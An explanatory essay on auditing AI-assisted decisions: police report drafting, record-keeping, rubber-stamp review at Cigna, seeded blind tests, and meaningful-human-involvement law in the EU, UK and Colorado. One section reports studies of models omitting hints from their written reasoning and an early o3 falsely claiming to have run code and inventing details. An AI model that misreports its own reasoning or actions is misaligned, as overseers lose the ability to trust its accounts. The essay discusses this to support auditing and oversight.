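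A body-camera recording cannot show whether the officer or the AI wrote a particular sentence in a police report. Suppose an officer shouts "Stop reaching!" during an arrest while the camera is pointing the wrong way, and the signed report states that the man reached for his waistband. That sentence is an eyewitness's account if the officer added it, but if the model wrote it, it may be only a guess based on the shout, and the officer read it without questioning it. The sentence looks the same in court either way, and by then the officer may sincerely remember seeing the man reach for his waistband.

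Jay Stanley of the ACLU warned in 2024 that an AI draft could affect an officer's memory in this way. He wanted officers to record their own recollections before seeing the draft, much as the benefits officer does before opening the fraud score. He also argued that writing a report makes officers justify their use of power, which they may do less carefully if the justification comes from a machine.

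In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that for now it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. It had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. An officer who signs such a report certifies something false, and a defence lawyer can use the mistake to attack everything else the officer says. Some errors are easier to catch. In Heber City, Utah, police were testing this kind of software while *The Princess and the Frog* played in the background, and a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog.

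Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires a notice on reports containing AI-generated text and a certification that the author has checked them. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, goes further:

- The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
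- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- It must also keep a trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings went into it.

The rule about the first draft is the most useful, because a lawyer can compare the draft with the signed report and see where the mention of the waistband came from. Under the law, a draft also does not count as the officer's own statement, so an officer who deletes a false sentence has not changed their story. This answers part of Axon's objection.

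California's law would have helped less in Birmingham, because a disclosure rule depends on the author knowing that AI was used. A commander who copies a line from an old plan may not know or remember where it came from. The law also does not expressly require agencies to keep a record of the prompt (the instructions the model received) or the exact version of the model.

### What to put in the record

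An institution can decide what to keep by thinking about what somebody will want to know after a mistake:

| Item | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|
| Input: the documents, images or audio that the system received | Did it have the fact that would have changed the finding? |
| Model version and settings | Is this the system that the institution tested? |
| Prompt, including any standing instructions from the vendor or employer | Did the wording suggest an answer? |
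| Raw output, before anyone edited it | Which statements in the signed document came from the AI? |
| Edits | What did the signatory notice and correct? |
| Sources checked | Did anyone confirm the statement, and against what? |
| Time of each step | Did the signatory form a view before seeing the finding? |
| Names of the user and the reviewer | Who can explain what happened? |

The institution has to save the raw output when the AI produces it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer a minute later. If the system searches the web, its sources change as well. For an AI agent, the record must also include the files it opened and the commands it ran.

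Like the override rate, the number of edits means little by itself, but it is more informative alongside the times and the sources checked. If an officer opened the recording at the minute when the suspect spoke and then left the quotation unchanged, that is decent evidence that the officer checked it.

Keeping these records takes little storage but can take a lot of staff time. If the prompt and output for one finding take up 10 kilobytes, an office with 20,000 findings a year needs 200 megabytes of storage for them. An official who handles 30 findings a day and spends two minutes on the record for each one spends an hour a day on records. The software should therefore save the input, version, prompt, output and times automatically, so that the official enters only what the software can't capture, such as a telephone call to the claimant.

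Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. Body-camera audio picks up children, neighbours and victims, and an AI draft may contain an accusation that came from a transcription error and that the officer rightly removed. In a complete record, that accusation could stay on file for years. The institution can reduce the risk by restricting access and by deleting the record when it deletes the decision. Instead of copying every document, it can also store a reference to the original and a hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. It then has to keep the original for as long as it keeps the reference.

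Lawyers may advise against keeping drafts because an opponent could demand them. A draft full of mistakes is embarrassing and gives the other side questions to ask. But it can also protect the signatory by showing that she found and corrected the mistakes. Without it, she has only her memory. West Midlands Police got into trouble when its leaders relied on what colleagues remembered. The case for keeping drafts is much stronger when a decision can take away someone's liberty or income. An office that uses AI to tidy up the wording of routine letters could reasonably delete its drafts after a few weeks.

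### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

Asking the model why it gave its answer is no substitute for keeping these records. The model will nearly always provide a reason, but, like the rationales that GPT-4 wrote for MIT Solve, the reason is not a record of how the model reached its answer. In a new conversation, the model usually doesn't have access to the earlier exchange.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a record made at the time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested how complete this reasoning is. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers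 checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to assess claims, and one claimant's file contains a note from a manager who suspects fraud. The model recommends refusal, and its reasoning cites only the bank statements. An auditor who has the logged input can see that the note was there and run the same version of the model several times with and without it. If the recommendation consistently changes when the note is removed, the note mattered, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

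Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined a model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which would also have given the right answer but was not the method it had used.

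Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and written reasoning still has some value. The evaluation organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it in writing. When METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the models had used the hints. So an auditor may learn a good deal from the written reasoning about a difficult calculation, but less about whether a manager's note changed the model's conclusion.

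A model's account of its actions can be wrong as well. In 2025 the research group Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, which had no tool for running code in those tests. The model still claimed to have run code on a laptop, and when users questioned this, it often made up further details to support the claim. An auditor checking a log of the commands the system actually ran would have found no record of that code. The software around the model has to write the log, and the model should not be able to edit it. The record can also include the model's explanation, filed with its other output.

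## Auditing whether the human review was real

The American health insurer Cigna had a doctor sign every denial that came out of its PxDx system, and it recorded how many each doctor signed. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

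PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna will cover each one. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system flags it, and a company doctor called a medical director signs the denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI system, but it raises the same question of whether the person who signed actually reviewed the case.

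At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. She signed the letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

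Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

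The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Neither a doctor nor a clerk needs to open the patient's file to confirm that a code is missing from a list. Much of the dispute is about whether this check counts as a medical review when a doctor does it.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over its use of PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) removed three of the six plaintiffs from the case. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that PxDx had not handled their claims, because it always generates a particular letter and they had received none. They had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, but he let the other three plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them, and let two of them argue that it had violated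 California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News quotes him as finding that it conflicts with the plain language of the plan if a medical director only pushes the button. At that stage, a judge must assume the allegations are true.

No court has yet decided whether the reviews were genuine. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the lawyers were questioning its witnesses together with those in a similar case in Connecticut. The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

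### Time per case and files opened

Time per case is useful mainly for proving that a review did not happen. If a file takes 45 minutes to read properly, an officer who signs after two seconds has not done so. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because the officer may have left the file open without reading it.

An average review time can hide large differences between files. Suppose an officer glances at 90 files for 20 seconds each and spends half an hour on each of another ten. Her average is more than three minutes, which describes none of the hundred reviews. Dividing her time this way may even be right, if she picked the right ten. When officers approve files in batches, dividing the time on the approval screen by the number of files measures how fast they clicked and misses any reading they did beforehand. So the auditor needs the time spent on each file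 across all screens, and a realistic minimum for each kind of finding, which can be as short as 20 seconds for checking a quotation against a page reference.

A minimum review time works only while staff don't know about it. If a manager announces that every review must last five minutes, officers will leave files open that long whether or not they read them.

The share of files opened is harder to explain away. An officer who never opened the bank statements, on screen or on paper, cannot have weighed them. But opening a document isn't reading it, and staff who know that someone is counting can open everything and close it again. The number can also make a careful officer look careless if she worked from a printed copy or settled the question by telephone. (Colorado has its own list of evidence that a review took place, which the next section covers.)

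The log is more informative for files the AI got wrong, because the auditor can check whether the officer opened the document that contradicted the AI's finding. This distinguishes officers who never opened the document from those who did and still trusted the AI.

### Overrides and differences between reviewers

Suppose an office handles 10,000 files a year, the AI's yes-or-no finding is wrong in 500 of them, and reviewers override 300 findings. The override rate is 3%, which fits very different kinds of review:

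| What the reviewers did | Errors caught | Errors signed | Sound findings overturned | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every override was right | 300 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One override in five was right | 60 | 440 | 240 | 680 |
| Signed everything unread | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The office in the second row would have made fewer mistakes without staff review. The override rate is also very easy to game, because an office that lets staff know it expects a 3% rate will get about 3%.

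The auditor can also learn something by comparing reviewers. If 20 officers share the files at random, each gets 500 and overrides 15 on average. Chance alone would put nearly all of them between about 8 and 22, so the auditor should look into an officer with 2 overrides or 45. The auditor can't tell from the counts alone which of the two is doing the job badly, because the one with 45 may be the only officer reading the files.

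If the office gives its hardest files to senior staff, differences between officers' rates may mean very little. Similar rates aren't reassuring either, since 20 officers who approve everything will all have the same rate. If managers publish the figures, officers will move towards the average to avoid attention.

A better check is to give the same file to two officers without telling them, or to the same officer twice, some months apart. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* applied both checks to fingerprint work. If two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one of them must be wrong, but these checks can't detect an error that appears in both answers.

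### Reversals on appeal

A person who appeals has a strong reason to find a mistake, and often has facts that the office lacks. But few people appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would challenge a PxDx denial. The bills were typically for a few hundred dollars, which many people will pay to avoid the trouble of appealing.

In a follow-up report, ProPublica described a letter to Cigna from the chair of a congressional committee about requests to approve treatment in advance. These requests came from a different part of Cigna's business, the Medicare Advantage plans that private insurers run for the federal health programme. Patients appealed about one in five denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't show how many denials were wrong, because nobody tested the ones that patients didn't appeal. Out of 100 denials, patients appealed about 20 and won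 about 16. The number of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 16, if the other 80 were all right, to about 96, if they were all wrong.

The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But poor, ill or confused claimants may give up on good cases.

People often mistake reversal rates for error rates. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, notes that plaintiffs allege that 90% of the denials made by some widely used coverage algorithms are overturned on appeal. The same month, Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, wrote about a social media post saying that the insurer UnitedHealth was using an AI with a 90% error rate. The error rate in the post probably came from the alleged reversal rate.

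A careful reviewer's denial can still be reversed if the patient sends in new evidence. Cigna says its medical directors will overturn a denial if an appeal establishes that the test was necessary. A low reversal rate can also mislead if the second reviewer relies on the same finding as the first. An institution can lower the rate by making appeals harder, or by quietly paying people who complain so that their cases never count as reversals. Appeals reveal only mistaken denials, because a claimant who wrongly receives money has no reason to appeal.

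### Seeded tests

None of these measures shows how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewers catch. To find out, the auditor can run a *seeded test* by adding a case with a known error to a reviewer's ordinary work, without telling her, and checking whether she catches it.

Take the office with 10,000 files again. Over a year, the auditor slips 60 extra files with wrong AI findings into the queue, and the officers catch 24:

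24 / 60 = 40% of errors caught

500 × 60% = 300 errors signed each year

Because the sample has only 60 files, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 29% to 53%. The number of errors signed each year is therefore probably between 240 and 360.

If officers caught 40% of the 500 errors, then 200 of their 300 overrides were right and the other 100 overturned sound findings. That leaves the 300 errors they missed and the 100 they introduced, so a year of review reduced the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 400.

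Even that is uncertain. At a detection rate of 29%, officers would have caught 145 errors and overturned 155 sound findings, slightly worse than no review. A larger test would settle whether the review helps. If officers caught 40% of 240 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 34% and 46%, and the review would do some good even at the lower end. Reviewing 240 files at 45 minutes each would take 180 hours of staff time.

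All of this assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the auditor's errors are obvious, such as a finding that a claimant born in 2019 has an undeclared husband, officers will catch a larger share of them than of the AI's real errors. If officers catch only 20% of the AI's errors, they sign 400 errors a year instead of 300.

Old AI mistakes make more realistic seeds than invented ones, but those that officers caught the first time are likely to be easier to spot than average, and those they missed are likely to be harder. The fairest source is a random sample of AI findings that someone has checked from scratch, whatever the officer decided at the time. The office may already have such a sample from testing whether the tool was reliable enough to use. The auditor then changes the names and dates so that nobody recognizes the file.

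Some of the seeded files should contain correct findings, because otherwise an officer who suspects a test can do well by overriding every finding. The software also has to stop each seeded decision before it takes effect, so that no real person receives a debt notice because of a test.

Seeded tests aren't reliable for ranking individual officers. Sixty files split among 20 officers gives each one three, and an officer who catches 40% of errors will miss all three about one time in five.

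### How a crime laboratory tests its own staff

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has run similar seeded tests since 2015. Most crime laboratories use open tests, in which analysts know they are being tested. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that when the US Centers for Disease Control sent medical laboratories both kinds of test, most got perfect scores on the open ones but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on tests disguised as patients' samples. The laboratories had been giving the open tests to their best people, repeating the analysis, or sending the samples to another laboratory.

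Houston's Quality Division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, prepares the tests. For blood alcohol it works like this:

1. The division buys blood with a known alcohol concentration and puts it in the kit that Houston police use for drink-driving cases.
2. Its staff invent a suspect and fill in the form, using a genuine police case number and the name of an officer who has agreed to take part.
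3. They send the kit to the police property room, where the laboratory collects it along with real evidence.
4. An analyst tests the blood and reports the result.
5. The division compares the result with the known concentration.

Analysts know that the laboratory runs such tests but not which cases are tests, though they are good at guessing. Some noticed that the handwriting on the forms was neater than a police officer's, so the Quality Division's staff started writing with their other hand. A fingerprint specialist recognised one test because "no one holds a crowbar like this". Another analyst recognised a gun that the laboratory had used before because it "smelled familiar". The director gives a $10 coffee card to anyone who correctly reports a test and collects a dollar from anyone who is wrong. The bets made the tests popular with staff, and the Quality Division learned from the reports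 how to improve them.

According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, the division submitted 973 blind samples from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* gives results for three sections. The laboratory counted no errors in 317 blood alcohol cases up to July 2018, or in 141 fingerprint and 25 firearms cases up to the end of that year.

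This is a good record, but it supports different conclusions in different sections. If no errors are found, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1% with 317 cases and about 11% with 25.

The laboratory's definition of a satisfactory result is also fairly generous. If an examiner searches the fingerprint database and the right person isn't among the candidates it returns, the case still counts as satisfactory. That is fair to the examiner, who never had the right print to compare, but in a real case the police would still not have identified the right person. Firearms examiners can avoid errors in a different way, by answering "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* reports no unsatisfactory results in 51 blind cases up to June 2021, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where the bullets or cartridge cases definitely did or didn't come from the same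 gun.

Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument. An instrument that passes may still give bad readings in the field, but nobody should trust one that fails. The same applies when a benefits office tests its officers with seeded files. A detection rate of 95% would be encouraging if the seeds were realistic. If officers caught only 40%, that would be worrying even if the seeds were too easy, because they probably do worse on real files.

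Test cases are easier to make in an office than in Houston because the evidence is mostly digital. An auditor can copy an old claim in minutes, whereas Houston's staff once fired bullets into a cow's liver to make them look less pristine. But Houston usually knows the right answer because it made the evidence, while the office has to work it out. Even Houston is occasionally wrong about the answer. One analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a test sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, probably because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample. When an officer disagrees with the expected answer, the auditor should recheck that answer before marking her wrong.

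### Sampling agreements as well as overrides

Every AI error that a reviewer missed is in a file where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Many offices look only at overrides, because those are the exceptions and a supervisor may have to approve them anyway. In the example, officers agreed with the AI in 9,700 files and signed about 300 errors, roughly 3% of those files.

The auditor should draw random samples of agreements and overrides, mix them, and have someone check them blind. A sample of 300 agreements would contain about nine errors, and a sample of 100 overrides would contain about 33 cases in which the AI was right.

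Reviewing 300 agreements takes 225 hours and gives only a rough estimate, since finding nine errors would be consistent with anywhere from about 150 to 540 errors a year. The 60 seeded files gave a narrower range in a fifth of the time. But the sample contains real errors, so its estimate doesn't depend on how well the auditor can imitate them. If the seeded test gives an estimate of 300 missed errors and the sample gives 900, the seeded errors were probably too easy to catch.

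If the auditor samples more heavily from refusals and accusations, the calculation has to allow for it afterwards.

### Who should run the audit

The officers' own manager is a bad choice to run the test, because she will have to explain a poor result and may be tempted to warn her staff. Careful review can also reduce the organization's savings. Cigna once estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. A medical director who opened those files and found good reasons to pay would have reduced that saving.

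Houston's Quality Division reports directly to the laboratory's executives, so the people it tests can't overrule it. But it is still part of the laboratory, which benefits from good results. An outside body has less at stake but has more difficulty making test cases that look real. In an experiment at a Dutch police laboratory, researchers hid 21 test cases among 779 real ones. The examiners recognized three as tests because each contained cartridge cases from more than one gun, which they rarely saw in a single request.

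A reasonable compromise is for an internal unit to build the test files while an outside auditor chooses the samples, keeps the answers and publishes the results. The auditor needs the power to insert test files and access to the raw logs, since summaries are not enough. The congressional committee asked Cigna how many claims each medical director had denied through PxDx and how often patients had appealed and won. Those figures would help an auditor assess volume, differences between doctors and reversals, but they couldn't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

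The law professor Jennifer Oliva has proposed state offices, staffed by data scientists and health researchers among others, that would test coverage algorithms before insurers use them and monitor them afterwards. Monahan, who reviews the proposal favourably, explains that its duties would fall on software vendors rather than health plans. That makes sense for checking the software, and it may help such a law survive a challenge under federal rules on employee benefits. But a vendor doesn't decide how many doctors an insurer employs or how long they spend on each file, so someone would still have to audit the insurer.

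### When the results should stop the use of a tool

The office should decide before the audit what result would make it stop using the tool, because almost any result will look tolerable once 20 officers depend on the tool to get through their work.

In the example, 4% of decisions (400 of 10,000) are still wrong after review. If the office had set a limit of 2%, it should suspend the tool for that kind of decision. But it also needs to know how well officers do without the tool. If they get 8% wrong on their own, switching it off would double the number of wrong decisions. The office may then have good reason to keep the tool while it improves the review, but it would have to use the measured results to justify doing so.

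What the audit must show should depend on how serious the decision is. The office can carry on sorting letters unless the audit shows that the error rate is above the limit. Before the office accuses anyone of fraud, the audit should show that even the highest error rate in the range is within the limit. A test with 60 files will often be too small to show that, so the office has to run a bigger one or leave the accusations to officers who haven't seen the AI finding.

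If the logs show that staff have been approving accusations without opening the files, the office should stop batch approval that day, without waiting for a statistical analysis. The office may not have to suspend the tool, because the fault could lie entirely in how staff use it. After any change, the auditor should test again with new files.

A suspension does not help people whose files the office has already closed. About 300 of the 9,700 findings that officers agreed with are wrong, and nobody knows which. Rechecking all 9,700 at 45 minutes each would keep more than four officers busy for a year, so the office should start with the refusals.

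## When the law treats the human as the decision-maker

Many laws on algorithms protect people only from automated decisions. Adding a person's approval may therefore exempt a decision from these laws, even if that person did not read the file and the approval would fail an audit.

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for an accountant's job and an AI system ranks them. A recruiter needs ten minutes to approve the list at three seconds a name, or ten hours to spend three minutes on each application. If the law treats both as human decisions, the company has a good reason to choose the faster review, because it pays for less of the recruiter's time.

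Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by requiring the person to take a real part in the decision. The standard is usually called *meaningful human involvement*, though each law words it differently. The tests are easiest to compare using the example of a rejected applicant who ranked 140th out of 200. The recruiter may have approved the whole list unread, studied all 200 applications along with the ranking, or read the top ten carefully and rejected the other 190 on their rank. In the last case, a log would show an hour of serious work, though she spent none of it on this applicant.

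### The European Union: when a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

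Early on, Europe's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which one click by a human would defeat the right. Their guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On that view, the decision is still solely automated when the recruiter approves the list unread.

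The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving her score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

Only SCHUFA could explain the score, but the lender had refused the loan, so each company could refer OQ to the other. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. It reasoned that OQ would otherwise have had no one to get an explanation from.

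If a vendor ranks the accountants and the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking, the vendor may therefore have made the decision, even if she signs it. Paperwork alone is unlikely to satisfy this test, because the test depends on how much the score determines the decision. But the Court did not define "strongly". A recruiter who follows a ranking nine times in ten may be deferring to it, or she may be reading every file and agreeing.

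Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public employment service that wanted to sort job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work. A lower court had found no automated decision because advisers made the final choice. The higher court sent the case back because the calculation could itself be the decision if it largely determined what the advisers did. The reasoning therefore extends beyond scores that one company sells to another.

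A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

Two courts in Amsterdam disagreed about the same human review at Uber. Uber had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud flagged by its software. It told the court that members of a specialist team had examined each case and that two of them had to agree. The district court accepted this description in 2021. In 2023 the court of appeal asked for proof of the review and found that the human part was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the employees were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken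 to the drivers before dismissing them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list when organisations may take solely automated decisions. The new text would make clear that they may do so under a contract even where a human could have made the decision. Because the proposal kept the word "solely", organisations would still have an incentive to add a nominal reviewer, though the change might weaken that incentive by making it easier to automate decisions openly.

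### The United Kingdom: a standard without a definition

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a phrase that previously came from guidance rather than statute.

The Act does not define meaningful involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was produced by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. This helps the applicant in 140th place, because ranking job applicants is profiling. The data protection regulator has long advised that involvement must be active rather than token, and that someone must weigh up and interpret the result before applying it to the individual.

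On that reading, the recruiter who approved the list unread was not meaningfully involved, and the one who read only the top ten was not meaningfully involved in rejecting number 140. The Act doesn't expressly require a recruiter to have enough time, or any information besides the AI finding. Crick starts from a parliamentary committee's view that a reviewer must be informed and independent, which is more demanding than the Act's wording.

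Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. They could rule out batch approval, or declare a brief check sufficient. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it, because it came after Brexit. It is therefore uncertain whether a vendor's ranking can itself be the decision in Britain.

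The Act also lets organisations fully automate more decisions. Unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, they may now automate it if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A company willing to do all this has less need to pretend that a human decided.

### Colorado: presuming that the output mattered

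Colorado's test starts with how much the machine's output affected the decision, whereas the European and British tests start with how much the human did. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the new law covers technology that companies use to "make, guide or assist" important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits. A tool can therefore fall under the law even if a human makes every decision.

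The limit is *material influence*. Under the Act's definition, quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. If both are true, the company must give a rejected applicant a disclosure, a chance to correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. The next section gives the deadlines.

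In August 2026 the department asked the public to choose between two ways of applying this definition:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is too minor to count | Its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. It can count even if other factors mattered more | It was not a substantial factor. It may be minor if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that helps the company | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supports the outcome, understood the subject, and had the authority to decide |

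A recruiter might study every application but let the AI score settle close calls. Standard 1 covers those decisions because the score made a difference. Under Standard 2, the company could argue that the applications played a much larger role than the score. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), companies would find it easier to escape the law under Standard 2, given how they use such tools today.

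The two lists of evidence also test different things. An entry the recruiter made before opening the ranking shows what she thought without it. Proof that she read the application shows only that she could have formed her own view. Some dermatologists who used CORA read its sources and still abandoned correct answers. Standard 1 was stricter, and its evidence was better suited to detecting influence.

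The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October. Both versions presumed that the output had materially influenced the decision when the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker had reviewed it or received data that the tool had screened, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed Standard 2 on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but objected to the last condition. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confused correlation with causation, because it would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. In Crenshaw's view, the rule would therefore penalise accuracy and give companies less reason to have humans review anything.

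The statistical part of this objection is right. In the earlier example of an AI system that is right 95% of the time and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the two agree in 770 of 1,000 cases even if the AI's output has no influence on the reviewer. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the output affected the decision.

But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. A reviewer with independent grounds should be able to say what they were, and under the interim draft those grounds counted in the company's favor. Review would help the company more under such a rule, if the company kept a record. The Chamber also argued that the presumption conflicted with the Act, which requires the output to affect the outcome. This argument is weaker because the Act expressly lets the department write presumptions to clarify the test.

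The Chamber wanted the department to exclude tools that apply fixed "if-then" criteria set by people, arguing that they exercise no discretion. A system like Cigna's PxDx, which compares a claim with a list, might then be excluded even if no doctor looked at the claim. Patients care whether anyone considered their case, and a simple tool can prevent that as effectively as a complicated one, even if people wrote the list it uses.

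Another trade group, CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, had complained in July that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's. Consumer groups took the opposite position. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) answered the department's early questions about how to define material influence. In October, it joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules, and one of its lawyers testified at the hearing on 26 October.

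The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that an output about a person, such as a rank, score or recommendation, had material influence if the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The quoted wording does not mention the outcome. If the condition that the Chamber attacked has been removed, the Chamber did not get the result it wanted, because the presumption now covers reviewers who disagreed with the tool as well as those who agreed.

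The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

A decision that went against the output also counts in the company's favour. Having enough time is an important addition, since neither August draft listed it. A company that gives its recruiter an hour for 200 applications will find it hard to argue that she had enough time.

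In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The law presumes that the score had material influence, but the company can probably rebut this if it has evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the company can't rebut the presumption. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, had reached much the same result under the August draft for a recruiter who hires from the top of a list.

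The Act itself leaves one gap. According to the Colorado Department of Law, a tool does not count under the Act as automated decision-making technology if people use it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. So a recruiter who reads an AI summary of each application may be outside the law, although a summary that omits an applicant's best job can get the applicant rejected as surely as a low score can. The word "solely" narrows the gap somewhat. A summary that calls the applicant a "weak candidate" looks more like a classification, and the August drafts treated any opinion or characterisation the tool produced as an inference, which could trigger the presumption.

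### When Colorado can enforce its rules

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules were not yet final on 3 December, according to Staney. BillTrack50's *Colorado Regulatory Process* explains that a rule takes effect 20 days after the state publishes the final version in its official register, or on a later date if the rule specifies one. The August draft specified 1 January, so the state has to publish the final rules by 12 December to meet that date.

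Enforcement of the 2024 law depends on a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought against the attorney general, Philip Weiser. The federal government joined on xAI's side. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports that Weiser agreed to a temporary stay in April, while legislators were working on changes, and said he did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement before the rulemaking ended.

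The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado approved the agreement in its *Minute Order* of 27 April 2026. The order bars Weiser from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. It also expressly covers any law that replaced the 2024 law during the same legislative session, as the new Act did.

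xAI has to make that request within 28 days of the "final adoption" of the rules. Counted from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. If the court takes final adoption to mean a later step, such as publication, xAI has longer. The judge has no deadline for ruling.

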